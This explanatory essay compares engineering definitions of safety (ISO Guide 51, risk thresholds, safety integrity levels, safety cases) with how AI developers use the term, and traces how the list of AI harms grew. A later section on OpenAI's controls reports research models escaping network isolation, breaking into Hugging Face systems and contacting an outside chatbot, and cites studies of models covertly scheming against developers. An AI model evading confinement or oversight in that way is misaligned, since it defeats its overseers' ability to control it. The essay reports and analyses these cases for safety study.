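# What "AI safety" means in military, commercial and consumer use, and why no single definition has held

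## The questions that a claim of safety has to answer

"AI safety" is a common name for the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. People apply the term to a companion chatbot that might leave a lonely teenager worse off, to the content filter a company buys to keep its customer-service bot from embarrassing it, and to software that helps a military staff choose targets. The same system can pass as safe in one of these uses and fail in another. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) found no clear consensus among practitioners or academics on what makes an AI system safe.

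Many kinds of organisation use the label "AI safety", and they apply it to many different risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They came from AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei), the AI safety institutes of Japan and Korea, the EU's AI Office, universities, and campaign groups such as ControlAI. The agenda puts users' mental health, child sexual abuse images, cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI under one heading. Armed forces have long had their own safety standards, but they now also face the question of what safety means for AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes a task force that the US Department of Defense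 set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for defence.

### What engineers mean by "safe"

Engineers already had a working definition of safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two federations of national standards bodies, publish a guide for people who write technical standards. *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers usually cite as Guide 51, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". ISO/IEC confirmed that edition in July 2025, so it is still current. The definition has barely changed since ISO/IEC (1990), which used "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and the current edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms.

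The definition depends on four other terms. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is anything that could cause harm. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. An accident is an unplanned event, or a chain of them, that ends in harm; the US military's system safety standard, which the engineering handbook SEBoK quotes in *System Safety*, uses the term "mishap" instead. The standard's drafters included "unplanned" deliberately, according to a briefing from NDIA, the US defence industry's association. The word matters more for weapons than for most products, because the harm a missile does to its intended target is planned and so is not an accident.

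The definition does not require zero risk. Guide 51 notes that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, and it advises writers of standards to drop the word wherever it adds nothing, writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" and "slip resistant" floor covering instead of "safe" floor covering. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, adds in its entry *safety* that the word's meaning shifts when it is combined with another, gradually in "product safety" and completely in "workers safety" or "safety belt". Product safety means protecting people from the product, workers' safety means protecting the workers, and a safety belt is the thing that protects. "AI safety" is the same kind of compound, so a listener can learn very little from its grammar about what is being protected, or from what.

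### Five questions and a heater

Anyone who calls a thing safe has answered five questions, openly or not: safe for whom, from what harm, in what use, at what level of risk, and on whose judgement. The procedure in Guide 51 addresses most of these questions. Designers identify the likely users, then the intended use and the misuse they can foresee, then each hazard. They estimate the risk and compare it with what is tolerable. If it is too high, they reduce it and repeat the process.

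An alert adult can use a portable electric heater with a glowing bar behind a wire guard for years without harm. But a toddler will put fingers through the guard, and someone with poor sensation in the legs may sit too close and not feel the burn. ISO and IEC use the term "vulnerable consumer" for people at greater risk because of age, literacy, a physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. They also want designers to consider other people the product affects, such as a family in the flat upstairs who could be harmed if the heater started a fire.

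Somebody had to decide which harms a heater's safety test should cover. Burns, electric shock and fire seem obvious. The heater can also produce an electricity bill that its owner cannot pay, but most people would call that a hardship and leave it out of the test. The definition of harm in Guide 51 excludes it too, because the bill does not damage anyone's body, property or surroundings.

The manual describes using the heater to warm a room, but people also dry socks on it, leave it on overnight and run it from overloaded extension leads. A manufacturer cannot dismiss this as the customer's fault, because Guide 51 requires the writers of standards to consider any misuse that follows from "readily predictable human behaviour". Safety also depends on where the heater is used. An employer can train staff, inspect the plug and ban the heater from the paint store. A private house has nobody in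 that role, so a heater that is safe enough for an office may not be safe enough for a nursery.

A claim of safety also has to specify what level of risk is tolerable. A heater bar hot enough to warm a room can burn a hand, so some risk remains whatever the maker does. ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks the ways of reducing it. Designers should first remove the hazard through the design itself, perhaps with a cooler surface, then add guards and protective devices, such as a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips over, and only then rely on warnings. The ranking reflects experience, since guards fail or people defeat them, and users ignore instructions. Guide 51 also cautions against reducing one risk in a way that creates another intolerable one. For example, a cut-out that trips too readily could leave a frail person in the cold. Some industries state the remaining tolerable risk as a number,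 but Guide 51 does not give one.

Who decides that the remaining risk is tolerable? Guide 51 refers to "the current values of society", but society as a whole does not make the decision. The manufacturer, the standards writers, a regulator, a fire insurer and a parent buying the product might each accept a different level of risk. The guide also lists conflicting considerations, including technical feasibility, the product's function and its cost, but gives no formula for combining them. It leaves open whether the standards committee or the manufacturer should carry out the risk assessment. Fearnley and Habli, who work in safety engineering, acknowledge that their discipline has no universal standard of acceptable risk and that decisions about it involve value judgements.

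These questions apply to software as much as to heaters. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested the first one on chatbots. They wrote questions about health and personal finance, modelled on Reddit posts, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Health care and finance professionals wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another AI model then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with the client's profile. Without the profile, the answers scored about 5, "safe". With it, the same answers scored about 3, "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients, and at least as high as before for clients with low vulnerability.

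In a second experiment, the team tested whether users could close that gap by explaining their situation. They added up to five facts about the client to the question, choosing either the facts that users said they would disclose or the ones that professionals thought most relevant to safety. Neither choice fully closed the gap. An AI model did the scoring, without a large-scale check against human experts, so the exact size of the drop deserves little weight. But the drop appeared with all three chatbots and in both subjects, which is consistent with the heater example.

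### Accidents and attacks

Harm can also be deliberate. Suppose the heater connects to the internet and a stranger turns it on at night to start a fire. Engineers commonly use "security" for protection against deliberate attack or misuse, and "safety" for protection against accidents and failures. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) urge AI researchers to adopt the same distinction, which they explain with a textbook example from communications.

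Alice sends Bob a message, *m*. Noise on the line might corrupt it, so she attaches a checksum, CRC(*m*), a short value computed from the message. Bob recomputes the checksum from what he receives, and a mismatch reveals the damage. This works well against noise but hardly at all against Eve, who can intercept the message, change it, and attach a correct checksum for the changed version. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code, MAC(*m*, *k*), that depends on a secret key *k* known only to her and Bob. Because an adversary, unlike noise, adapts to the defence, evidence that a system is safe against accidents can be worthless as evidence that it is safe against attack.

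A product can do well on safety and badly on security, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues describe a self-driving car that drives safely in normal conditions but is open to hackers, and a medical AI system that guards its data well but harms patients through built-in bias. The two also overlap, since a hijacked car can crash. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi and colleagues (2024) observed that training language models to behave as their makers intend reduces accidental harm but does not hold up well enough against people trying to defeat it.

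Many who speak of AI safety include deliberate misuse in it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Their glossary defines security more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the system's source code. If a criminal plainly asks a chatbot for help with a fraud and it complies, their glossary makes this a failure of safety, because there was no technical interference. Lin and colleagues instead assign deliberate exploitation to security, though they concede that misuse is hard to classify. When a company calls a model "safe", readers therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether the company tested it against deliberate misuse or only for mistakes.

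The confusion between "safety" and "security" did not begin with AI researchers. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared how the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications define the two terms and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Many languages use one word for both. Spiekermann lists German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad* and Swedish *säkerhet*, so translating "AI safety" may lose the distinction.

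### A model with no fixed use

Much of today's AI lacks the obvious purpose that the heater has. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a foundation model as a general-purpose AI model designed to be adapted to a wide range of tasks. GPT and Claude are familiar examples. The model is only one component of the system that people use, which developers build by adding other parts, such as a chat window and content filters. In this respect it resembles a heating element, which one buyer may build into a toaster and another into an incubator for newborn babies. The element's supplier cannot sensibly promise that it is "safe" for both.

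That leaves the third question, in what use, unanswered, which makes the others harder to answer because the use largely determines who is exposed and to what. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that no standard way exists to assess "general" safety. They compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. This matters in practice because, as they document, developers and governments now propose to use foundation models in military intelligence, target acquisition and decision support. A good score on general puzzles is poor evidence that a model is safe for any of those uses.

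Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In a 2025 letter, *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, Ng called "laptop safety" an obviously flawed notion because only what someone does with a laptop can be safe or unsafe. But IEC 62368-1, a standard listed in the bibliography of Guide 51, does set safety requirements for information and communication equipment, including laptops, because such equipment can catch fire or give a shock. The standard does not cover fraud committed on a laptop. "Laptop safety" seems absurd in Ng's example only because he leaves the second question, from what harm, unanswered.

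Ng also gives the counter-example of an unsafe aeroplane, which is likely to have an accident even with a skilled pilot because the fault lies in its construction. Foundation models can have faults of that kind too. Some tend to flatter users and confirm harmful beliefs, and that tendency can carry over into a therapy app, a tax adviser or a staff officer's briefing tool built on the model. In engineers' terms, tests on a bare model can reveal a hazard, which is a potential source of harm. They cannot by themselves establish the risk, because the likelihood of harm depends on who encounters the hazard, how often, and whether they can avoid it. Such tests are worth running, but passing them does not establish that a product built on the model is safe.

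A developer could also answer the third question with "any use at all". That may be the only honest answer for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Casper and colleagues want developers to test these models for worst-case misuse before release, including by retraining them to cause harm, because users can remove the safeguards fairly easily and nobody can recall the files afterwards. But under that answer, everyone is at risk, the harms include whatever the model can help bring about, and somebody still has to set a tolerable level for all of them together. Khlaaf and Myers West think so broad an assessment is intractable.

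## How engineers decide what is safe enough

Safety engineers keep the task manageable by first naming one use for the system. They then follow Guide 51, working through the hazards and reducing each risk until it is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds hazardous events, the occasions when a hazard can do harm. For example, a tank of hot solvent is a hazard, and the tank bursting is a hazardous event. The engineers record any remaining risk and set out their reasoning and evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use and setting. They repeat the process whenever the design or setting changes, until the system goes out of service.

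### Where the threshold comes from

Most of these steps are technical, but setting the acceptable level is not, because measuring a tank cannot show how many deaths a year people ought to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West use two terms for this step. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or a person will withstand. A risk threshold turns that tolerance into a limit, above which somebody must act and below which they may accept the risk.

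Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. When utilities proposed building reactors in the 1960s, the public asked whether the reactors were safe. According to Cornwell and Meyer's *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"* (1997), there was no established method for answering that question. Starr proposed one in 1969 that relied on comparing risks.

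Starr held that in a democracy technologists should only provide estimates, such as how often an accident will happen and how many people it will hurt, while society sets the threshold for acceptable risk through its decision-makers. Starr saw experts setting that threshold themselves as a sign of autocracy.

An example from Starr shows why engineers cannot decide what is safe enough from figures alone. One accident disables one person for a year, and another disables 365 people for a day each. Both cause 365 days of disability. But people who judge by what each individual suffers will call the first accident worse, because each further day weighs more heavily than the one before. Somebody has to make a value judgment about whether to count that way or use the plain total.

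In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) also suggested an upper bound of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year per million people, arguing that people normally accept risks of that size in everyday life. Designers would aim for a much lower figure to allow for errors in their estimates.

The lower figure, unlike the upper bound, contains an error. Starr's abstract gives it as 10⁻⁸, with "0.1 deaths/yr/million" in brackets, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 deaths per million. Khlaaf and Myers West repeat the error when they quote the line in a footnote. Starr adds that the target is about one-hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. That would give 10⁻⁸ if the natural risk is one in a million a year, or 10⁻⁷ if it is one in 100,000.

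In the 1981 paper an engineer proposes the threshold, which also blurs the division of labour that Starr recommended. Starr inferred society's tolerance from the risks people already run. That inference is open to doubt, because someone who accepts the danger of driving has not agreed to an equal danger from a nearby reactor. Starr partly allowed for this by proposing that the plant compensate its neighbours, who bear most of the risk, as part of its operating cost. Khlaaf and Myers West say that democratic deliberation largely set American safety thresholds. That can be true even where an engineer suggested the number, as long as elected representatives or regulators were free to reject it.

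Organisations differ widely in the risk of death they consider tolerable. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists 10⁻³ a year for the Canadian Dam Association, 10⁻⁴ for large industrial plants under Britain's Health and Safety Executive, and 10⁻⁶ for nuclear facilities under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Netherlands applies 10⁻⁵ to existing facilities and 10⁻⁶ to new ones, presumably because rebuilding an old plant costs more than designing a new one well.

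A limit alone would let an operator stop reducing risk once the plant met it. British regulation therefore adds the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The operator should fit a £5,000 valve that would halve the chance of a fatal leak, but may decline to build a £50 million bunker that would remove a one-in-ten-million chance of one death. Because the test is "grossly more", a cost slightly above the benefit does not excuse inaction. Feakins and colleagues note that the judgement falls to the "risk owner", the person or body responsible for the risk, who must document what they did about it. So British practice leaves more of the decision to the company than Starr's picture of society on one side and technologists on the other would suggest.

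### From a threshold to a piece of equipment

Engineers can turn a threshold into a requirement for a particular device. Suppose a factory heats solvent in a closed tank. The temperature control sticks about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year, and without protection the tank would burst each time. A burst has a one-in-five chance of killing the nearest worker. If the tolerable risk of death for that worker is 10⁻⁵ a year, the Dutch figure for existing facilities, the tank may burst at most 0.00001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.00005 times a year, or once in 20,000 years.

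The factory therefore needs a protective function, such as a separate sensor that cuts the heat when the solvent gets too hot. To find how often it may fail, engineers divide the tolerable rate by the rate at which the hazard arises:

0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 failure in 2,000 demands.

Engineers grade such functions by Safety Integrity Level (SIL). Khlaaf and Myers West give the four bands:

| Level | Chance of failing on demand | Risk reduction factor |
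|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

One failure in 2,000 is 0.05%, so the sensor and its cut-off must reach SIL 3. This requirement depends heavily on the threshold, and also on the design. Under the Dutch figure for new facilities, which is ten times stricter, the same tank would need a reduction factor of 20,000 and a SIL 4 function. Under the original threshold, a better temperature control that stuck only once in a hundred years would lower the factor to 200, and SIL 2 would be enough.

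Proving the number is harder than calculating it. To be 95% confident from testing alone that the function fails no more than once in 2,000 demands, the factory would need about 6,000 consecutive demands without a failure. With one real demand every ten years, that would take 60,000 years. Engineers instead trigger the function on purpose, study the failure records of the same parts in other plants, and calculate the failure probability from that evidence. This works only if the parts continue to behave as they have in the past. Feakins and colleagues mention safety engineers' long-standing reservations about SILs, but still think AI developers could use industry standards of this kind.

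### The safety case

A tank can still be unsafe even if its sensor has the right rating. If the sensor shares a power supply with the temperature control, one fault can disable both. Maintenance staff may skip the tests, or the factory may switch to a solvent that boils sooner. In the safety case, engineers have to explain why, despite these risks, the evidence supports the claim that this tank, in this factory, meets its threshold.

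Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and regulations made in 1992 required operators of offshore installations to produce them too. Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a main claim into smaller claims and links those to test results and other data. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

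A company can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made to sell a product, which engineers call "paper safety", or it can file the case and never look at it again. As one remedy, Khlaaf and Myers West mention the "defeater", a statement of something that would make the safety case's argument fail, such as "the sensor and the control share a power supply". The engineers must then rule it out.

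### The charge against AI developers

AI companies have adopted much of this vocabulary. Khlaaf and Myers West, whose main concern is military use of AI, argue that the companies changed what the words mean and lost the thresholds in the process. They call this "safety revisionism".

Engineers say AI developers have merged "safety" with alignment, or with keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Alignment concerns whether a system pursues what its designers or users intend. Engineers also ask whether carrying out that intention would be dangerous. If an operator sets the temperature of a solvent tank too high, the tank will burst even though the controller holds it at exactly that temperature.

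Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about the term "red-teaming". In computer security, it means a staged attack to test whether an organisation can detect an intruder and respond. AI developers use it to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. This resembles what engineers call stress-testing, and developers learn little from it unless they have first specified which harms would matter in which setting.

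Their main example for "safety case" is Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its most capable models. The version they examined refers to "a robustness target set based on a safety case". They object that this reverses the order, because society's tolerance for risk should set the target and the safety case should then show that the system meets it. In the tank example, the factory would be writing its safety case first and deriving the permissible number of bursts from it. They also object that the framework lists the safety case among the measures that reduce risk, since an argument does not reduce risk by itself.

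DeepMind's policy appears to have changed. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, an essay on a personal website, the framework's steps are early-warning tests, an assessment of the initial risk, mitigation, an assessment of the remaining risk, and finally risk acceptance and safety cases. Engineers would recognise this order, and it answers part of the complaint.

The complaint about thresholds is harder to answer. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve companies with published policies of this kind. Every policy in the original 2024 study used capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. Feakins and colleagues see DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as a possible counterpart to SILs, but a SIL limits how often the protection may fail, while a capability level describes how dangerous the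 thing behind the protection is, much as one might record how hot and how full the tank is. A company can use a capability level to decide when protection becomes necessary, but the level does not specify how good that protection must be.

Khlaaf and Myers West give examples of claims that lack such a standard, including the claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe". Joshua Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the founding papers on AI safety cases in 2024, were more specific. Feakins and colleagues quote them as counting "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths" as a catastrophe. This defines how severe the harm must be, but a threshold also needs a likelihood.

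Feakins and colleagues share some of this criticism, but their main objection is that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a model and base the claim that it is safe on tests that found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers test their engines against bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development. A comparable case for an AI model would cover the choice of training data and methods, and would continue after release. Ryan Greenblatt, a critic within the AI safety community, has argued that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence from the beginning.

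### What capability tests can establish

Developers can reasonably reply that the calculation for the tank needs a known use and a record of failures, and that a new general-purpose model has neither. The model may also differ so much from its predecessor that the earlier failures are a poor guide to how it will fail. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on such systems. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that combining capability tests with systematic safety thinking can be constructive, but they deny that the tests amount to a safety assessment.

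Capability tests can support a safety argument without a list of the model's uses. If a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, it cannot do so in a hospital, a school or a terrorist's flat. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have drafted a template for this type of inability argument, which concludes that a model cannot carry out novel cyberattacks. The argument is weakest where it moves from "our tests did not find the ability" to "the model does not have it". Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses "no risk", without an argument to connect them.

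An inability argument also holds only until the model can do the dangerous thing. After that, the model's safety depends on safeguards, and somebody has to say how often those may fail. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, which reduced the rate of scheming (a model covertly working against its developers) from over 10% to under 1%. Nobody knows whether the test situations were a fair sample of real ones, but if they were, this would be a reduction by a factor of more than ten, enough for the bottom of SIL 1. Whether under 1% is good enough also depends on what happens in the remaining cases, which the percentage doesn't measure.

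The method is even harder to apply to the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity seems infinite. They suggest that ALARP helps because it lets a risk owner stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm counts as infinite, no cost is disproportionate, and ALARP would require the developer to keep spending forever or give up the model. ALARP helps only after somebody has put a finite value on the loss, and engineers have no special authority to do that.

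Some people propose average human performance as the safety threshold for AI systems that take over human work. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this because AI systems fail in ways that differ from human failures and are harder to predict. Their objection is strong for an AI assistant to a staff officer, which may make new kinds of errors that nobody is watching for. It is weaker where the harm can be counted, as with deaths per mile driven, because a death is the same harm whatever kind of failure caused it. Even there, society would have to agree that matching human performance is good enough.

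### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This admission is close to the developers' reply above. But OpenAI's guidelines apply to training, well before release, so they partly follow the whole-life approach that Feakins and colleagues want.

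*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure. After the training team has written its safety case, another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, the company must start its plan for pausing all the affected runs. The dissenting report serves as a defeater, and the rule about pausing affected runs keeps the safety case in use after it is written. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them, but as procedure they are much closer to traditional safety cases than the charge of revisionism suggests.

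OpenAI described its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model passes through research, staff use and public release, with a safety review before each move. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains its most capable models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the isolated environment. OpenAI calls this "red-teaming", using the word in nearly its old security sense of a staged attack on a defence.

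A central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers wrote no stop function into their own programs. If the control breaks down, the output of frontier research models stops, a design engineers call fail-safe. Like the sensor on the tank, the control has one fixed job, so OpenAI could trigger it thousands of times and publish how often it fails. General models have no fixed use, which explains why they have no failure rate but doesn't excuse the lack of one for the control.

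Such a rate would still leave out the harder part of the problem, which is that a capable model, unlike the sticking temperature control, may search for gaps in its confinement. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI research model got past the controls on its internet access through an internal service that supplied software components, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September another agent used a badly configured address service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. The 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic trigger gives the order to stop, and most of the delay in September came before that. Incidents like these begin a failure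 record, but the next failure may take a route that nobody has seen.

Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, called for layered safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI now has layered safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West's charge is strongest on the thresholds. The figures in the two news reports are times and procedures, and neither report gives a tolerable rate of escape, misuse or death. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, permits the release of a highly capable model once the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, a phrase without a number. ALARP has no number either, but regulators can apply its test of gross disproportion between cost and benefit. OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI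 Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The gap has mattered more since September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can therefore no longer argue that Astra is safe because it is unable to cause this kind of harm. It has to argue that its safeguards are good enough, which requires a standard for how good they must be.

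Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside organisations increasingly help check the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent evaluators of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. In Starr's terms, they supply figures, and the company still sets the threshold. OpenAI has also proposed limits that all leading developers would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, but the proposal leaves open where to set the limits and what counts as adequate.

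## How the list of harms grew

Someone has to decide which harms count before anyone can set a threshold. For the heater, the list included only injury and damage to property or the environment. Lists for AI range from a chatbot user's low mood to human extinction, and include unfair loan decisions and fake news. Fearnley and Habli explain this growth using concept creep, an idea from psychology.

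### Bullying, then and now

*Concept Creep* (2016), by the University of Melbourne psychologist Nick Haslam, introduced the idea that several of psychology's words for harm, including abuse, trauma and prejudice, had gradually come to cover far more than they used to. A word creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of harm, and vertically when they apply it to milder ones.

*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes how the meaning of "bullying" expanded. In the 1970s, it meant intentional, repeated aggression among children toward someone less powerful. The term then spread horizontally, to new settings and behaviors such as workplaces, the internet and shunning, and vertically, to less severe acts, including those that were unintentional, happened only once, or targeted an equal or a superior. On the broadest reading, accidentally leaving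 a colleague out of one lunch is bullying.

Not all words for harm have broadened in meaning. Haslam and colleagues describe a computer analysis of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, which found that some of these words had. "Addiction", for instance, became less associated with drugs and more with habits such as gaming. But a review of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of psychiatry's diagnostic manual found no general loosening of the criteria. A claim that a word has broadened therefore needs evidence about that word, ideally from two dates.

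Haslam expected that widening a word's meaning could draw attention to neglected suffering, but could also trivialise severe cases and make people over-sensitive to minor ones. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, a 2020 study, associates the hopeful view with the political left and the complaint about over-sensitivity with the right. The argument over "AI safety" later divided along similar lines.

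### What AI added to the engineers' list

Fearnley and Habli take the safety engineers' definition as their baseline and find two horizontal additions to its list of harms and one vertical.

One horizontal addition is systemic injustice, meaning harm that unfair social structures do to whole groups or institutions. For example, hiring software trained on biased records may keep rejecting qualified applicants from one ethnic group. Fearnley and Habli cite the UK's AI Safety Institute, which counted discrimination and a system's influence on democracy among "safety-relevant properties". They also cite a discussion paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit that included bias and labour market disruption. That year the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the government for an "expansive" definition. Its own list included poor working conditions among the people who help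 to build AI.

The other horizontal addition is existential risk. They cite the European Network for AI Safety, which describes the subject as safeguarding humanity from uncontrollable AI, and a 2024 study that found members of the AI safety research community mainly interested in preventing long-term catastrophes. They also cite a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, in which he feared that humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth.

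The list also grew vertically, to include less severe harms to emotional wellbeing. Engineers already counted severe psychological injury such as trauma, and newer work on AI also includes anxiety, loneliness and dependence on a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli cite researchers who want safety benchmarks to cover offensive language or mental health, as well as the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems. They think much of this growth comes from concern for vulnerable users, because a remark that most people would ignore can seriously harm someone who is already unwell.

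Haslam looked mainly to culture for the causes of creep. Fearnley and Habli give more weight to the technology, since a chatbot can befriend a lonely teenager or write propaganda, which a reactor's control system could not. But this explanation partly undercuts the claim that the concept changed. Early X-ray machines burned their operators in a way no earlier machine had, but burns already counted as harm, so people could object without a new meaning of "safe". The engineers' old definition also covers a breakdown caused by a chatbot. The concept has widened only where people count harms that the old definition would have excluded regardless of cause, such as a passing low mood or an unfair refusal of a loan.

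Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the widening is progress. One benefit they see is broader risk management, in which assessors examine the people and institutions around a model as well as its data and design, and can see how one risk feeds another. They also expect better safety cases, because developers can no longer assume that everyone means physical injury by "harm", and so have to specify which harms their argument covers and for whom. Better safety cases are still mostly a hope, because nobody has set a tolerable rate for the erosion of democracy, as regulators have for deaths near a dam.

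The problems they describe largely affect the research community. Its members argue over what the label covers, and some engineers avoid it because they don't want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism, the philosophical movements behind much of the work on existential risk. Making the field responsible for every bad outcome may also leave researchers with too much to do and no clear idea of their job.

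### Where the word started

Whether the meaning of "safety" has crept depends on what it meant originally, which is open to dispute. Fearnley and Habli say that their definition is dominant in industry but not the only one in safety engineering. They also acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular. Haslam's claim about bullying concerned one word over several decades, whereas Fearnley and Habli are partly comparing two professions that may always have used "safety" differently.

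Safety engineering was never quite as narrow as the baseline implies. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) points out that safety engineers have long studied technology together with the people and organisations around it. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights drew on conventional safety science, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, and still treated discrimination and bias as safety issues. Fearnley and Habli anticipate this objection and reply that engineers treated injustice, if at all, as a secondary concern, which is a more modest claim about a change of emphasis.

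In the history given by Albergotti and Nerlich, "AI safety" covered existential risk from the start, and bias was added later. Albergotti writes in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024) that for most of the previous decade, the people who used the phrase were a small group worried about largely theoretical catastrophes, while researchers on bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. Nerlich, in *AI safety* (2024), dates the wave of interest to 2015, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for safety research.

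Alondra Nelson, who led the White House work on the Blueprint, told Albergotti the opposite. In Nelson's account, academics and the "trust and safety" teams of technology companies founded the field and always defined safety broadly, and the British government then tried to narrow it to future advanced systems. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published four years before the summit, gives some support to the idea that the word was never settled. Its section on the vagueness of safety began by noting that definitions varied with context. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), want the field to include every effort to prevent harm from AI.

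We can't tell which of these histories is right from a count of news articles. Nerlich reports that English-language coverage of "AI safety" rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but that measures how often journalists used the phrase, not how broadly they meant it. The most likely explanation is that several groups were already using the phrase for different things, and after ChatGPT they had to discuss it with one another. The list would then have grown largely by combining the harms each group already had in mind.

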